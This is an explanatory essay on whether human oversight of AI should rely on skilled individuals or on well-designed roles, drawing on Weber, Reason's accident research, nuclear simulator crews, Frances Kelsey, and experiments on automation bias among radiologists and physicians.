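# Should oversight of AI in organisations depend on skilled people or on the design of roles?

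## What is the difference between a safeguard that depends on a person and one that depends on a role?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist might correct a scan report that software drafted, or a company director might refuse to let a new model go on sale. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and people in many fields regard it as the last protection against harm from a faulty system.

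Human oversight is often a weak safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes overseers who miss wrong outputs or intervene badly, and some who add their own biases. It also warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any means to do it. An organisation can improve oversight by looking for excellent people, or by designing the role, with its procedures and technical locks, so that any qualified person can do it adequately.

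An *overseer* is anyone whose task is to detect problems with an AI system and act on them, from a reviewer of single outputs to a board member. The *occupant* of a post is whoever currently holds it. A safeguard is *person-dependent* if it becomes much more or less likely to fail when its occupant changes or leaves. It is *role-based* if its duties, powers, procedures or technical locks belong to the post, so that it works about equally well with any qualified occupant.

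Real safeguards depend partly on a person and partly on a role, to varying degrees. Suppose two companies each employ a head of safety. At the first, engineers hold back a doubtful release because they trust her judgement, and she habitually asks for the raw test logs. At the second, the release software will not publish a model without the head of safety's signature, and under a written rule, whoever holds the post receives the logs. If both heads of safety resign, the first company loses most of its safeguard. The second keeps the signature requirement and the rule, but its safeguard still gets worse if the successor reads logs less well.

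That thought experiment is a rough version of the *change-of-occupant test*, which compares how likely a safeguard is to fail when different qualified people hold the post and when the post is vacant. The less that likelihood changes, the more the safeguard depends on the role rather than the person.

### Four places where oversight happens

Overseers work at different distances from the system. Those closest to it review individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital AI tool that looks for acute bleeding in head CT scans, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist who overrides one wrong result is doing what they call real-time oversight.

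Review before release covers the system as a whole. Someone reads the evidence about a model, typically a report of test results, and decides whether it may go into use. The closest match in the framework is systemic oversight, where, for example, a developer tracks the system's performance over many cases and retrains it when performance drifts.

An officer with *stop authority* has the right to halt work, training or release without first asking permission. The clinical lead in the hospital example comes close to having this authority. The lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the digital health team and reports to the vendor, and no step in the example requires the lead to ask permission.

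A board or an outside auditor is furthest away, reading summaries and making few but broad decisions. The hospital's governance committee makes a decision of this kind when it restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. The framework also has a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces laws and contracts. The officer might, for example, use patient reports to order the developer to retrain the model.

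Replacing one person affects a hospital and a company differently. A large hospital has many radiologists, so one who reads scans poorly affects only a fraction of them, and colleagues will probably notice. A company may have only one officer with the authority to order a stop, who uses it once in several years, if at all. An officer too timid to use that authority may be indistinguishable from a good one until the company needs a stop.

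The number of people involved is a poor measure of the number of safeguards. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, the human figures stand for roles rather than individuals, so one radiologist can be both a user of the tool and an overseer of it. Conversely, when they applied the framework to hiring and wrote down who decided what, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

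### Weber on the office and its holder

The idea that a post exists apart from the person who holds it is much older than AI. It is central to the German sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, published after his death in 1920. Under what he called legal authority, people obey impersonal rules. They obey an official only because the rules give that official power, and only within the limits of that power. Each office has defined duties, the authority needed to carry them out, and specified means of compulsion with conditions on their use. Officials keep written records, and they do not own their position or the equipment and money that come with it.

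Weber argues, in a selection reprinted in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019), that an office, once established, tends to continue and pass to another incumbent. He contrasts this with older rulers, who carried out important measures through personal trustees and courtiers, giving them loosely defined commissions created for the occasion. He also contrasts it with charismatic authority, which rests on personal trust in a leader's exceptional qualities. When a company's engineers defer to a head of safety because they respect her, her authority is a little charismatic in this sense, since what she can stop depends on how much they admire her.

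Weber thought bureaucracy needed skilled people as well as good design. In his view, applying an office's rules properly takes specialised training, and he wanted examinations or diplomas to decide who could hold office. He attributed the superiority of bureaucracy mainly to technical knowledge. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, likewise include merit and a specific set of competences, along with rules and impersonality, in their summary of the model. The entry requirement is therefore part of the office, which is why the definition of a role-based safeguard refers to any *qualified* occupant.

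Two of Weber's remarks raise a problem for relying on a board to oversee AI. He observed that a trained permanent official usually prevails in the long run over a minister who is nominally his superior but not a specialist. He also noted that ministers and presidents are the only office-holders in the modern state who need no technical qualification, so the top of a bureaucracy is never purely bureaucratic. Similarly, a board can have every formal power over an AI model and still depend on what its engineers choose to explain. Weber was describing an ideal type, a deliberately exaggerated description that he did not expect to find in pure form in history, but the difficulty he saw at the top seems real.

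### Reason's two approaches to error

The contrast also comes from the study of accidents. In *Human error* (2000), an article for doctors in the *BMJ*, the psychologist James Reason distinguished a person approach from a system approach. Followers of the person approach attribute the unsafe acts of nurses, surgeons, pharmacists and others in direct contact with patients to forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation. Their remedies include frightening posters, disciplinary measures, retraining and additional procedures. Followers of the system approach expect people to err even in the best organisations, so they build defences and, after an accident, investigate how and why those defences failed.

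Reason's contrast differs from the one between person-dependent and role-based safeguards, because his person approach is about blaming individuals, not relying on talented ones. A company can hire the best reviewers in the field and never punish anyone for a mistake. Reason even lists new procedures, which are an obvious way to strengthen a role, among the habits of people who blame individuals. His arguments against blame therefore do little to weaken the case for relying on talent. He reports that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were judged blameless, but a better mechanic might still have avoided some of them.

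Reason also argued in the article that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is involved. If he is right, a replacement in the same job could make a similar mistake.

*State of science*, a review of research on human error (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), describes how Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist who joined a US Army Air Force laboratory in 1942, studied frequent crash landings of the B-17 bomber. The switches for its flaps and landing gear were identical and side by side, and pilots used them in sequence. In the rush of landing, pilots retracted the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other. Fitts and Jones, who built on this work in 1947, wrote that practically all pilots sometimes made errors with cockpit controls, regardless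 of experience or skill. According to the review, such errors virtually disappeared after the redesigns. Redesigning the pilot's role solved a problem that better pilots would not have solved. Still, grabbing the wrong lever is a slip, and everyone agrees afterwards which lever was right. A reviewer who has to judge whether a model's test results hide something dangerous faces a harder task, and it is less clear that any change of shape or layout would help as much.

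Reason's picture of layered defences has become better known than the two approaches. A hazardous technology has many layers of protection, including engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people, and procedures. Ideally each layer would be intact, but in practice each is like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm follows when holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes come from *active failures*, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. The rest come from *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses, such as understaffing or an unworkable procedure, that result from the decisions of designers and managers and may lie dormant for years. A reviewer who overlooks a fault in a test report commits an active failure. If her manager gave her one afternoon to read four hundred pages, that time limit is a latent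 condition, and it will remain for the next reviewer.

Reason, the best-known advocate of the system approach, counted skilled people as one of the layers of defence and did not want to remove them through standardisation. He pointed to high reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, such as nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. They run by ordinary hierarchy in quiet times. In an emergency, control moves to the experts on the spot, and the organisation treats their ability to adapt as one of its most important safeguards.

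The approach has since spread widely in medicine. *From Blame to Learning* describes how the London Protocol, a method for investigating clinical incidents first published in 2004, replaced the search for a culprit with a search for the conditions that made the error possible. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* reports a concern that this shift has gone so far that nobody is accountable for outcomes. A role-based safeguard has to address this concern, because a specific person must still be responsible for the role's duties on any given day.

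### What leaves with the overseer and what stays

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight. It covers the AI system's task, the oversight process, and the task, technology, personnel and organisation of the oversight layer. The table applies the template's main entries for personnel and organisation to a reviewer who checks a model's test report, and adds what happens when someone else takes over the post.

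| Ingredient | Heading in the template | For a reviewer of test reports | When the occupant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Overseer | Can interpret results and notice a missing test | Changes |
| Authority | Overseer | May refuse approval | Stays, if the post carries it |
| Responsibility | Overseer | Must check every report against set thresholds | Stays, if the post carries it |
| Intentions | Overseer | Wants to find faults more than to please the release team | Changes, within limits |
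| Composition | Organisation | Works alone or in a team | Stays |
| Rules | Organisation | Follows a standard procedure and audit protocol | Stays |
| Escalation | Organisation | Knows where to take a dispute | Stays |
| Reporting | Organisation | Enters incidents in a log | Stays |

The template's division between personnel and organisation differs from the division between person-dependent and role-based safeguards. The template lists authority and responsibility under the overseer, but an organisation can attach both to the post. Only competence and intentions leave with the person.

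An overseer's intentions depend only partly on the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a list of four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: causal power over the system, epistemic access (an adequate understanding of what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions. The paper itself argues that fitting intentions need sustained motivation, which depends on how the organisation has designed the work. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Under such a target, even a conscientious reviewer may soon become careless.

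### One reviewer and three miss probabilities

In an invented example, a company's test team writes a report on each new model, and one reviewer must approve the report before release. The *miss probability* of this check is the chance that the reviewer approves a report when it contains a serious fault. We assume it is 0.05 for a skilled reviewer, 0.10 for an average one and 0.30 for a weak one. Out of 1,000 such reports, they would pass 50, 100 and 300 respectively.

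The chance of a bad release depends on both the reviewer's miss probability and how often faults occur. If a share *f* of all reports contains a serious fault and the reviewer's miss probability is *m*, then a share *f* × *m* of all reports will be both faulty and approved. The ratio between two reviewers does not depend on *f*, so the weak reviewer lets through six times as many faults as the skilled one whether faults are common or rare.

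By the change-of-occupant test, this safeguard depends strongly on the person. The post's written duty and power to block a release ensure that somebody will look at the report, but they don't determine what that person sees in it. The job description doesn't contain the three numbers, so an organisation would have to estimate them from trials or records.

The size of the difference between reviewers depends on who counts as "qualified". If the company introduces an entry examination that the weak reviewer would fail, the remaining range runs from 0.05 to 0.10, and the sixfold difference becomes twofold. The company has then made the safeguard more role-based by selecting people more strictly, much as Weber would have advised. However, an examination may not be able to tell a 0.10 reviewer from a 0.30 reviewer.

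A safeguard can do well on the test and still be bad. If a procedure is so rigid that every reviewer who follows it misses 30% of serious faults, it works equally well whoever holds the role, but it is as bad as the weak reviewer. Judging a safeguard therefore requires looking at how high the probability of a miss is, as well as how much it varies between reviewers.

Engineers who study human reliability have a simple way to put people and procedures into one calculation. *SPAR-H*, a method from the nuclear industry, starts from a nominal error rate for a type of task and multiplies it by eight factors for the conditions of work, as *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* explains. Experience and training make up one factor and procedures another. In its basic form:

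error probability = nominal rate × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor 8

Suppose a better procedure halves every reviewer's misses, so that the three probabilities become 0.025, 0.05 and 0.15. Replacing the skilled reviewer with the weak one now adds 125 missed faults per 1,000 instead of 250, but the weak reviewer still misses six times as many as the skilled one. That ratio would fall only if the procedure cut weak reviewers' misses by a larger proportion than skilled reviewers' misses. Some procedures may well do so, but a tool that only experts can use would raise the ratio.

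## What does a skilled overseer add?

The reviewers in the invented example differed sixfold in how many faults they missed, and radiologists have differed by more than that on a real task. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 screening mammograms, 30 of which came from women with cancer. Their average *sensitivity*, the share of cancers they caught, was 84%, but individual scores ranged from 63% (11 cancers missed) to 97% (one missed).

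Some of that range is luck, because the test included only 30 cancers. If every radiologist had a true sensitivity of 84%, chance would typically spread 28 scores from about 70% to 97%. The best radiologists may therefore have been lucky, but the worst scores are harder to explain by chance, since at least two radiologists scored as low as 63%.

The radiologists also differed in how many healthy women they cleared, from 34% to 85%. The set included 170 healthy women, so chance explains little of that gap. A radiologist can catch more cancers simply by calling more women back, so part of the difference between radiologists is how readily they raise an alarm. Similarly, a reviewer who refused every AI release would let no bad ones through but would also block all the good ones. The seven radiologists who did not routinely read mammograms caught about the same share of cancers as the 21 who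 did (84% against 85%), but cleared only 56% of healthy women, against 66%. In this group, regular practice was associated with fewer false alarms but no visible difference in misses.

### Reactor crews in a simulator

Researchers at Halden in Norway put fourteen crews of licensed nuclear operators through accidents in a full-scope reactor simulator to check how well engineers can predict human error. In one accident, a tube burst and leaked radioactive water into one of the plant's steam generators, and the crew had to find that generator and isolate it. The crews practised this twice a year at their own plants. They took between 10 and 21 minutes, and only one crew missed the 20-minute limit.

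In a harder version, a steam pipe broke at the same moment and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak failed. The crews took between 20 and 45 minutes, and half missed a 25-minute limit. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) gives the failure counts for this task and others, including two that also had an easier and a harder version.

| Task | Conditions | Crews | Missed the limit |
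|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator | Standard leak | 14 | 1 |
| | Broken steam pipe, no radiation readings | 14 | 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Standard loss of water supply | 10 | 0 |
| | Two of three level gauges stuck too high, weak pump | 10 | 7 |
| Shut a backup valve when a relief valve sticks partly open | Indicator correctly shows "open" | 7 | 0 |
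| | Indicator wrongly shows "closed" | 7 | 7 |

Skill made no difference in the valve task. All seven crews with the wrong indicator failed and all seven with the correct one succeeded, so the crews that failed would probably have succeeded with a working indicator. Differences between crews did matter in the other two hard tasks, where some coped and others didn't.

A single run does not prove that the successful crews were better. The crew that came last on the standard leak met the limit on the hard one. Another crew was slightly faster than the median on the standard leak but took 45 minutes on the hard one, longer than any other crew. All seven crews that were late with emergency cooling still started it within 25 minutes of the generators running dry, so missing a limit was less serious than it sounds. The researchers had also deliberately made some scenarios much harder than the accidents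 safety analysts usually model.

According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, differences in how crews divided tasks, passed on information and made decisions were an important cause of differences in their performance, and most methods for predicting human error leave them out. How well a safeguard works can therefore depend on the particular team, and may change when one member leaves.

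### Forecasters who stay good

To show that skill lasts, researchers have to score the same people many times. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had the chance to do this between 2011 and 2015, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament. As *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains, five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events, and the organisers judged them by the Brier score. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give it in this form for a yes-or-no question:

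Brier score = 2 × (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

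Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and named the top 2% of each season *superforecasters*. Each season lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which summarises Tetlock's book, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year. If the ranking had been pure luck, about 2% would have kept their status. Superforecasters were also more accurate when looking 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were when looking 100 days ahead.

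Estimates vary on how stable forecasting skill is. AI Impacts gives a correlation of 0.65 between all forecasters' performance in one year and the next, while Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between the leaderboards of successive seasons. Squaring these figures suggests that earlier results account for between 14% and 42% of the variation in later ones.

Evidence in Atanasov and Himmelstein strengthens the case for relying on people. They cite work suggesting that the skill of the forecasters in a crowd may matter more to its accuracy than the method for collecting and combining their forecasts. They also find that credentials are a poor guide to skill. Forecasters' scores on one half of a set of questions correlated at 0.75 with their scores on the other half, but education correlated with accuracy at only 0.13 in one study and 0.03 in another. An organisation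 that fills an oversight post by checking degrees may therefore appoint someone of almost any ability.

The project put the superforecasters in teams with each other, which probably explains some of their lasting success. Their skill was also unusually easy to identify. By contrast, an officer who rules on four AI releases a year would need 25 years to make 100 decisions, and might never learn which were wrong.

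### People who check AI systems

There is much less evidence about overseers of AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on the subject as either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Several recent experiments measure how well people catch AI errors, but there still seems to be no figure for how much individual reviewers differ, comparable to the radiologists' range of 63% to 97%.

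In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance. Each person had six programming tasks: two with a hidden defect, two with an obvious one and two with none. Success in resolving defects varied widely by task, from 8% on one to 75% on another. People who rated themselves as more proficient in Python, a programming language, oversaw the agents more effectively, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that an overseer needs to know the subject more than the tool. But each person met only two hidden defects, which is too few to tell whether an individual overseer was skilled or lucky.

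Qualified professionals can still miss most errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of them, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports. Their miss probability was roughly 0.7, more than twice that of the weak reviewer in the invented example. If a few of these physicians did much better than the rest, a hospital would gain a lot by finding them, but the average does not show whether any did.

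Better tools do not automatically make up for a difference in skill. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a record of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

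### When the procedure runs out

A procedure covers only the hazards its writers foresaw. When something else happens, whoever is on duty has to notice that the procedure no longer fits and work out what to do instead. If such surprises cause a large share of serious accidents, an organisation needs people with good judgement however carefully it designs their roles. The need to handle surprises is probably the best reason to rely on skilled people, and the Halden experiment includes a small demonstration of it.

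In the hard version of the leak, the emergency procedure's step for identifying a leaking steam generator required operators to look for radiation, and there was none to see. They could see the water level rising in one generator, but that step did not list the level as a reason to act. Most crews worked out what the rising water meant and moved to the correct procedure without a specific instruction to do so. They took almost 21 minutes on average, compared with seven in the standard version.

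The stuck gauges posed a similar problem. The procedure told crews to start emergency cooling when the level in two of three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the gauges stayed slightly above 12% while the generators emptied, so a crew that followed the rule literally would never have started the cooling. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes operators who did follow instructions literally, even when this conflicted with goals they understood well, apparently because it saved them mental effort under stress. A reviewer who works through a fixed list of AI tests could make the same mistake when a model fails in a way the list doesn't cover.

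Novel situations require somebody to exercise judgement, but skilled people won't necessarily exercise it well enough. The seven crews with the misleading valve indicator were experienced professionals, and all of them failed. In a companion study with four American crews, a failed electrical panel set off so many alarms that they masked a loss of cooling water to the reactor's main pumps. All four crews failed to respond properly in time.

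It is also hard to select people for this ability. An exam covers only situations the examiner thought of, so a high score is only indirect evidence of how someone will handle a situation nobody thought of. The crews' uneven results on the easy and hard leaks suggest that even a small change in the problem can change how crews rank.

### Letting the expert decide

The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe studied how high-reliability organisations, the aircraft carriers and power plants that Reason admired, deal with surprises. They called the habit Reason described, of handing decisions to experts in an emergency whatever their rank, *deference to expertise*. Seniority is a poor guide to who should decide, because the person who understands a fault may be a junior technician who has worked with the equipment for years.

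Weick and his colleagues argued that reliable organisations vary what they do while staying constantly alert to failure, rejecting the common view that reliability comes from doing everything the same way each time. Reason adopts their view in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution* (2008). He goes further than in his earlier article and warns managers against trying to eliminate variation in human behaviour, because people's small adjustments keep imperfect systems working. He contrasts the human as hazard, who makes errors, with the human as hero, who recovers from them.

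His examples come from observations of heart surgery on newborn babies. In one, a surgeon learned that a baby had a rare arrangement of coronary arteries that he had never repaired successfully, so he asked a colleague with a good record in such cases to operate. In another, a surgeon left a swab inside a baby's chest and ignored the scrub nurse who kept telling him that her count was one short. After ten minutes she refused to pass him any more instruments, so he had to look for the swab, which had been pressing on an artery. The counting routine revealed the problem, but getting the surgeon to act on it took a nurse who was willing to defy him.

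The organisation determines how often experts can act on their judgement. In a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but had little authority in their team and had to compromise on practices they considered important. Hiring better data scientists would not have solved this problem. Deference to expertise therefore requires both an expert and a rule or habit that lets the expert overrule a superior.

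Reason also saw a drawback in relying on heroes. He cites a study by Tucker and Edmondson, who watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals deal with problems such as missing supplies and broken equipment. On 93% of the occasions they observed, the nurses found a quick local fix and carried on caring for patients without addressing the cause. Managers who could have removed the cause often never heard about it. Similarly, a gifted overseer who quietly corrects every bad test report may hide how bad the testing is, and her successor will inherit the bad testing without her ability to correct the reports.

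### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

A well-known example of an overseer preventing harm is Frances Kelsey, who joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical officer in 1960. One of her first tasks was to review an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The applicant, the William S. Merrell Company, expected quick approval. Kelsey considered its evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more for over a year, while the company resubmitted its application and complained to her superiors. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy, and Merrell withdrew the application in 1962. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

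Kelsey's post gave her legal power. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the FDA could withhold approval if the evidence was incomplete. But the company could start selling if 60 days passed without an objection, so Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete to keep thalidomide off the market. If the post had been vacant and nobody else had acted, the drug would have gone on sale by default.

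Kelsey herself contributed persistence and knowledge. She had a doctorate in pharmacology as well as a medical degree, and during the Second World War she had studied how pregnant rabbits and their foetuses process quinine, a malaria drug. Early in 1961 she noticed a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She pressed Merrell about it, then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. American law did not specifically require companies to test for harm to a foetus, so a reviewer who checked only the legal requirements could have missed the question.

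The rescue needed both the legal power and a reviewer willing to use it. If Kelsey had lacked the power, the company could have ignored her concerns. A more compliant reviewer would probably have let the same power lapse after 60 days. Kelsey also had support within the FDA, where a chemist and another pharmacologist found faults in the application too, and her superiors did not overrule her. But her post could not prevent all the harm, because trials needed no approval. Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials, and some American children were born with defects as a result.

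In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had actively approved it. This is a *default stop*, a rule that work cannot proceed until someone has made the required check. Later reviewers no longer needed Kelsey's stamina to keep a drug off the market, but they still needed to know which questions to ask.

### Counting the failures as well

Kelsey is famous because thalidomide turned out to be dangerous. If it had been harmless, her year of objections would have looked like obstruction, and few people would remember it. Reviewers who approve a dangerous product seldom become famous, so a collection of well-known cases contains far too many successes. Ten celebrated rescues would mean a success rate of 50% if overseers had 20 chances to make one, but only 1% if they had 1,000, and the stories alone are not enough to establish the rate.

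Reason describes one of the failures in detail. In 2001 a young man being treated for leukaemia at a hospital in Nottingham received an injection of vincristine into his spine, where the drug is usually deadly. Hospital rules required a specialist registrar to supervise the junior doctor who gave the injection. The registrar had been in his post for three days and was not yet supposed to do clinical work. When the junior doctor asked whether vincristine should go into the spine, the registrar failed to see why the question mattered. The patient died about three weeks later. The supervisor's post was filled, so a skilled registrar might well have saved him. But many earlier safeguards had also failed, including the rule that the hospital should give vincristine and the drug meant for the spine on separate days.

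A larger example has the same gap. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an opinion article in favour of experienced overseers, describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. Those more than 500 correct interventions are a real benefit. However, that success rate covers only the scans on which a radiologist disagreed with the tool. To estimate the miss probability, an organisation would also need to count the scans on which the tool was wrong and the radiologist accepted its answer.

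The same article warns that experts are as prone as novices to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard University worried that people will watch AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. If he is right, a skilled overseer's miss probability may rise over the years even if the same person stays in the role.

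Skilled people may also do more good than the records suggest, even if the famous rescues exaggerate their contribution. Reason, following Weick, points out that safe outcomes attract little attention, so nobody records most of the small corrections that prevent accidents, while investigators study each accident at length. Experiments avoid both biases when the researchers know how many faults there are to find. On that kind of evidence, the average radiologist caught 84% of cancers, and the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught a third of the errors at best.

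## Can training and talent programmes make overseers reliable?

An organisation that can't find enough skilled overseers can train its own staff or hire from programmes that prepare people for AI safety work. Either way, the training has to counter automation bias, because an overseer who accepts whatever the machine produces won't catch its errors.

### How automation bias works

Automation bias tends to build up gradually. At first an overseer checks each output carefully, but this takes time and rarely turns up an error, so she begins to check less. She also sees the machine's answer before she has formed her own, which makes it easy to look for reasons to agree. By the time the machine makes a serious mistake, she is confirming outputs instead of examining them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, describes a radiologist who reaches this stage by about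 the hundredth scan.

Overseers may not have enough time to check carefully. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

An overseer with automation bias may act on a false alarm, or overlook a fault because the machine didn't flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment on the second kind of mistake. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small, and the researchers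 had deliberately included many AI errors.

Even so, patients may be better off with the AI. Suppose an AI tool flags 90 out of 100 cancers, and readers confirm all 90. If they find 39% of the other ten, they miss about six cancers. Without the tool, at a sensitivity of 71%, they would miss 29. If they used the tool but stayed as alert as they were without it, they would miss only about three, so automation bias doubles the number of missed cancers.

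A Swedish trial, also described by Sánchez, found a benefit of this kind in practice. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a tool on this evidence. However, the trial measured how well people and AI detect cancer together, which doesn't show that the people are good at catching the AI's mistakes.

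Automation bias may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. If the underlying problem is how people take advice, a course about the weaknesses of AI may address only part of it.

### Does expertise protect an overseer?

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

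| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, as the middle column shows. A hospital that used a good AI system and looked only at overall accuracy might therefore never learn which of its radiologists could catch the system's errors.

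The percentages probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

In newer experiments, AI errors mislead inexperienced people the most, but the results for experts vary. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only seven when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings with or without the false mark. Experts did better here than in the mammogram experiment, though 30 readings are too few to show that they are immune.

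*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, compared junior radiology residents with advanced ones who had completed a dedicated period of training in breast imaging. Misleading AI output nearly halved the junior residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the advanced residents did about as well as with correct output. The training may have protected them, but they also had more general experience, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

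These results fit the earlier finding that people with more Python experience supervised programming agents better, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Someone who can work out the answer independently can compare the AI's answer with their own. But such knowledge usually takes years to acquire, and many organisations hope for something quicker.

### Twenty hours of training about AI

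A short course in AI literacy teaches people what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to question their output. It is an obvious way to meet legal requirements that overseers understand AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians who had taken such a course resisted bad advice from a language model.

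All 44 physicians in the trial in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with serious errors inserted for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations.

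Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The group with faulty recommendations also named the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases against 90.5%. Only three of the six cases contained an error, so the average may understate the harm. If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, physicians lost about 28 points on the cases with errors.

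The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it. To measure the benefit, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with correct or faulty advice. The effect of training on automation bias would then be:

points lost to faulty advice without training − points lost to faulty advice with training

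Trained physicians lost about 14 points in this trial, but how much untrained physicians would have lost is unknown. If they would have lost 30, the course more than halved the damage, and if they would have lost 14, it had no effect. The course could even have made things worse by giving physicians more confidence in a tool they felt they understood.

A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan diagnose cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without. The paper concludes that physicians urgently need AI education, but this trial didn't test the effect of training either. Every participant had been trained, so the comparison measured the value of access to the model. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians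 who used it, so they must have rejected or failed to use some of its good advice.

Sánchez reports that an earlier trial, which involved no training, found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4. Physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it. The difference between the two trials may not be due to training, because physicians without AI scored 74% in the earlier trial and 42.6% in the later one, so the participants, the cases or the marking must have differed a great deal.

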